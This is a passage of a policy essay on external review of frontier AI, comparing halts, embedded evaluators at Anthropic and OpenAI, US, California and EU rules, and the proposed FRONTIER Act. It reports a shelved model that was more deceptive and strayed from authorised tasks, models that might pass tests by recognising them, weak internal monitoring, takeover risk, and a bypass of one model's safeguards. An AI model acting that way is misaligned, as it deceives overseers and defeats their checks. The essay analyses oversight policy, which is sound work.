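Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that review is not enough because nobody, including reviewers, knows how to make a superintelligence safe. They want governments to prevent its development until researchers have solved this problem, which could take decades, while people continue to use existing models. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely than 10 percent and millions of times less deadly. The idea has some support among specialists. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

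If the risk really is 10 percent, the comparison with nuclear power is hard to rebut. The expected death toll would be 800 million, over six million times the 120 that Kent thought too many for RHIC. But the benefits of AI are also far larger than a collider's. Gardiner's rule required cancellation only when people had little to gain by going ahead, and someone with a fatal disease has a great deal to gain. A twenty-year halt might therefore lead to many more deaths than a one-year review would.

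A long halt also needs to produce knowledge. Scher and colleagues would forbid research that brings superintelligence closer, but some safety research may depend on studying more capable models. If so, the halt could last indefinitely, because researchers could not gather the evidence needed to end it. Scher and colleagues would have to answer that current models are already hard enough to control to keep safety researchers busy for years, which is plausible.

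### Where the disagreement lies

People who disagree about frontier AI development often share the same values and differ mainly about the facts. Few would accept a 10 percent chance of an AI takeover to gain a few months, or delay new medicines by a year to avoid a danger that doesn't exist. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus that would settle the factual disagreements.

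The most important question is whether a dangerous model would first fail in small and visible ways. If it would, developers can find and fix many problems through trial and error, and review mostly needs to make sure that companies report their failures and act on them. If a model's faults could stay hidden until it was too powerful to stop, review has to happen before the company uses the model internally. The speed of progress also matters, because a warning helps only if there is time to respond.

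How much a delay in one country achieves depends on how far ahead the leading companies are and whether they can protect their model weights. The number of deaths a delay would cause depends on how soon AI would produce cures and how long patients would wait for them, and nobody has measured either.

The chance that reviewers would find a real danger, *d*, is the least known quantity, even though it changes the thresholds in the table by a factor of 50. It may also be the easiest to investigate. Researchers could deliberately train models with hidden faults, give the models to reviewers who don't know what the faults are, and count how many faults the reviewers find. Unplanned faults may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the result would probably be an upper limit on *d*.

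## How outside review of frontier AI works now

Reviewers' chances of finding a hidden fault depend partly on how much the company lets them see. In autumn 2026, two leading American AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, began letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Governments have also written rules, but in the United States and the European Union, companies don't yet need anyone's approval to train a frontier model or use one internally.

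### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) likens the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is only partly right, because banks do not choose their examiners and METR is at Anthropic by agreement. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

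OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR again, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. METR can now compare the two companies, but it may miss the same problems at both.

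### What METR found

Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe through *misalignment*, or pursuing aims their developers did not intend. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that a higher risk would have been detected.

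A safety case that depends on a model being weak stops holding as models get stronger. METR's review appeared three months after the date it covered. About two weeks later, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, so a safety margin that would once have lasted a year would last about six months.

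METR also saw examples that were left out of the public version of Anthropic's report. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR published this criticism five days after Anthropic announced the new access, which is some evidence that the access had not made METR reluctant to criticize the company.

### A release that OpenAI stopped itself

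In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

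Self-assessment can therefore stop a release, even amid strong commercial competition. OpenAI shelved this model before it had announced any embedded assessors. But the model misbehaved visibly, and the tests might have passed one that behaved well because it recognised a test. OpenAI also set the standard itself and could change it, and shelving a release does not by itself end a model's use inside the company. We also can't tell from one reported success how often such tests fail, because a model that should have been stopped looks like any other until something goes wrong.

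### Voluntary tests for the American government

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Officials then ask companies to hand over any model above a classified threshold for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure, get early access. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the draft had allowed 90 days, but the White House worried about American competitiveness. Companies can refuse, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*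 notes that the order explicitly does not require licensing or preclearance.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the process are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge it. Tests of hacking ability also do not show whether a model is misaligned or could help someone make a biological weapon.

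Companies can also submit models to CAISSI (formerly CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to transfer three senior staff to the White House. The centre remains independent of the AI companies but is less independent of the administration, which wants American AI to stay ahead.

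The government has more power over frontier models than the voluntary order suggests. Ten days after the signing, it issued an export control directive that in effect suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's Fable 5, which was already in use. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, says that another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier safety tests. The government later lifted the restrictions without saying what had made the model safe. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) writes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, the government already has a form of approval power, but companies cannot know in advance what the government will require.

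### State and European rules

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new model when they release it, and regularly send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's approach, in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and officials check their claims. Illinois has passed a similar law, and New York's is due to take effect in January 2027. ARI objects that none of these laws guarantees an adequate framework, because a company could publish a weak plan and follow it.

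The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, so officials may hear of a model during training. Developers can choose to comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have. Signatories must also submit a safety report on each model, normally by the time it goes on the market. They must have outside evaluators test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. Under the Act, the Commission can enforce these rules from 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, fine the developer, and restrict or recall the model.

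| Arrangement | Stage reviewed | Reviewer | Access | Approval power | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Mainly internal use | Six METR staff | Similar to an employee's | None | Yes, with narrow redactions by Anthropic |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Depends on the agreed scope | Four organisations | Depends on the agreed scope | None | Yes, but OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |
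| US voluntary framework | Before early release to partners | NSA and other agencies | The model, for up to 30 days | None under the order | Tests and threshold are classified |
| California's SB 53 | Internal use and release, through company reports | State officials | What companies submit | None | Companies publish; the state can issue anonymised summaries |
| EU rules and code | Notice during training; report by release | The Commission, and evaluators the company appoints | The Commission can demand documents and the model | None beforehand; it can restrict or recall a model | Companies publish summaries where needed |

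None of these is fully external review before operation. The embedded evaluators are best placed to notice a danger that arises during internal use, but the companies picked them, so they are closer to a panel chosen by the project. The companies do not choose the NSA, but they can decline its tests, which come after they have trained the model and may have used it for months. California's officials mostly read what companies write. The Commission comes closest in law, since companies do not choose it and cannot lawfully refuse it. However, it may not receive its main report until the day of release, and a model that a company keeps entirely to itself may fall outside the rules.

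### Who could block a model under the new proposals

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A month later, a Democratic congressman was still pressing for a committee vote, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the 11 bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

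The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a private verifier licensed by the government. The verifier would examine training, internal use and release, and report to the company and the government at least every six months. A company would not need the verifier's agreement to train, use or release anything. If the verifier found the safeguards inadequate, the company would have 14 days to say how it would respond, and the verifier would then give an opinion on that response. The bill sets no separate penalty for rejecting the verifier's advice, although a company that broke its own published framework could owe up to $1 million a day.

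Under the bill, a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and only the Secretary could then suspend the model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it based on new findings. At a hearing, the Secretary would bear the burden of showing adequate evidence for the order. This process would be the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

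Verifiers would judge a model's safeguards acceptable if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. The bill sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. A verifier who found a 1 in 1,000 chance of a model killing everyone, or 8 million expected deaths, could still approve the model by predicting that its medical discoveries would save 10 million people. A limit agreed beforehand, as Kent proposed, would rule this out.

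Sexton's main criticism is that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before release, whether a model should be blocked. Sexton would make that decision compulsory and give it to either the federal testing centre or private verifiers. Senate negotiators have discussed a bill with a similar power. According to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the government could block the release of certain advanced models, and companies could challenge a block in court. Nobody had published the bill's text by mid-September.

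ARI would have government examiners inspect each developer from the start and set minimum standards that could rise but not fall. Developers know most about the technology, so ARI would let them contribute to the standards but not write them. The rules would cover internal use as well as release. Senior officials could order an immediate halt to dangerous work, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. ARI also notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for a federal law; Anthropic's dates from June 2026.

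| Proposal | Who could block | What they could block | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Training, internal use or release | After finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Third Way's plan | Federal testing centre or licensed verifiers | Release | Before release, if the model fails its review |
| Senate draft | Federal government | Release of certain advanced models | When the government judges a model unsafe |
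| ARI's plan | Named senior officials, then a court | Training, internal use or release | At once, for 72 hours unless officials go to court |

### A threshold that could only rise

The FRONTIER Act and ARI's plan start at 10²⁶ training operations, like California's law. That threshold is ten times the EU's and a hundred times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. DeepSeek-R1 would fall below all of these thresholds except the one for the ban.

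As better algorithms reduce the computing that models need, any such threshold misses more of them. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 10²⁵ in two years. It would then fall below the American threshold, though it would be just as capable. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could only raise the threshold, which would exempt even more models. ARI would let the regulator adjust it and eventually replace it with a measure of ability.

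### What reviewers may publish

CERN could publish its whole safety case, but a full account of an AI model's safeguards could help someone defeat them. In METR's November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. That may be true, and a faster race could be dangerous. But the redaction also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell which reason mattered more.

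A reader with no stake in the company could tell whether a redaction protects a real secret. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would have to describe and justify each redaction in a verifier's report, and officials could ask for the full text. If they thought a redaction was too broad, a senior Commerce official would review it within 30 days. Real secrets would be safer than under full publication, and officials would be better able than under the present agreements to spot information withheld for the company's convenience.

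Employees are another source of information. The bill would let anyone report a safety incident confidentially, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary, points out that the bill drops an earlier draft's whistleblower protections. Without them, an employee could lose their job for telling the government about a danger.

### Too few testers and too little time

Sexton puts the federal testing centre's budget at $15 million and thinks it needs at least $100 million a year. A developer just large enough to need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act would spend over $3 billion a year on AI, more than 200 times the centre's current budget. ARI finds no healthy market of independent verifiers, so private firms could not yet fill the gap. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and technical staff and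 take no money from the developers they would assess.

Deadlines matter more when testers are scarce. Suppose a team would find half of all serious faults in 90 days, with the same chance each day of finding any fault that remains. In 30 days it would find about a fifth. The first month is still the most productive, because it takes a third of the time of the full review and finds two-fifths as many faults. A short deadline is therefore a reasonable default, but a poor rule when testers have seen something they cannot yet explain. The June order allows a company to release its model after 30 days even in that case.

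The FRONTIER Act's timetable is even slower. Its licensing rules would be due 180 days after it became law. A company could then wait up to a year after the first verifier got a licence before hiring one, and the first report might take another six months. Even without licensing delays, the first report could come about two years after the Act became law. Christiano estimated a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year.

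### Who pays the verifier

Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would choose and pay their own verifiers, and Sexton warns that this could turn the verifiers into rubber stamps. As partial protection, the bill would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry. They could lose their licence if a model they passed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had warned about the failure. But catastrophes are rare and contracts come up for renewal regularly, so a lenient verifier might prosper for years. The bill would also shield verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct.

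ARI would eventually give each developer two verifiers for each kind of risk, one that the developer chooses and one that the government assigns. If the chosen verifiers regularly found fewer faults than the assigned ones, officials would have evidence that developers had captured the verifiers they chose. However, politicians can pressure government reviewers, which is why some people prefer private firms.

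Few people have the expertise to review frontier AI, so everyone recruits from the same small group. By the time Carnegie published *Trust but Verify*, one of the paper's writers worked at Anthropic, another at the California office that receives reports of AI incidents, and one of its advisers at OpenAI. This overlap makes it hard to find a reviewer with no ties to the industry, though it does not show that any of the three is biased.

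### Acting before the evidence is in

*Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in a bad policy, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. California has responded by making companies produce evidence first. This imposes little burden and will improve later laws. But like trial and error, it depends on dangerous models failing in small ways before they fail catastrophically.

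The Fable 5 directive shows what can go wrong when officials act quickly. They stopped a widely used model because of one report, then could not or would not explain why it was safe to restore. Requiring strong evidence prevents that, but it also limits what reviewers can do about an uncertain danger. The FRONTIER Act covers only "foreseeable and material" risks, which leaves out unknown unknowns, and it requires the Secretary to find the risk imminent. It is unclear whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of a takeover would qualify, although in the last section's example a 1 in 40,000 chance justified a year of review.

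ARI's emergency orders would need similarly strong evidence, but if people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, its plan would require the developer to halt further development or deployment until they settle the matter. This could make a company wait for an answer before using a model internally, whereas Third Way's plan would make it wait before release.
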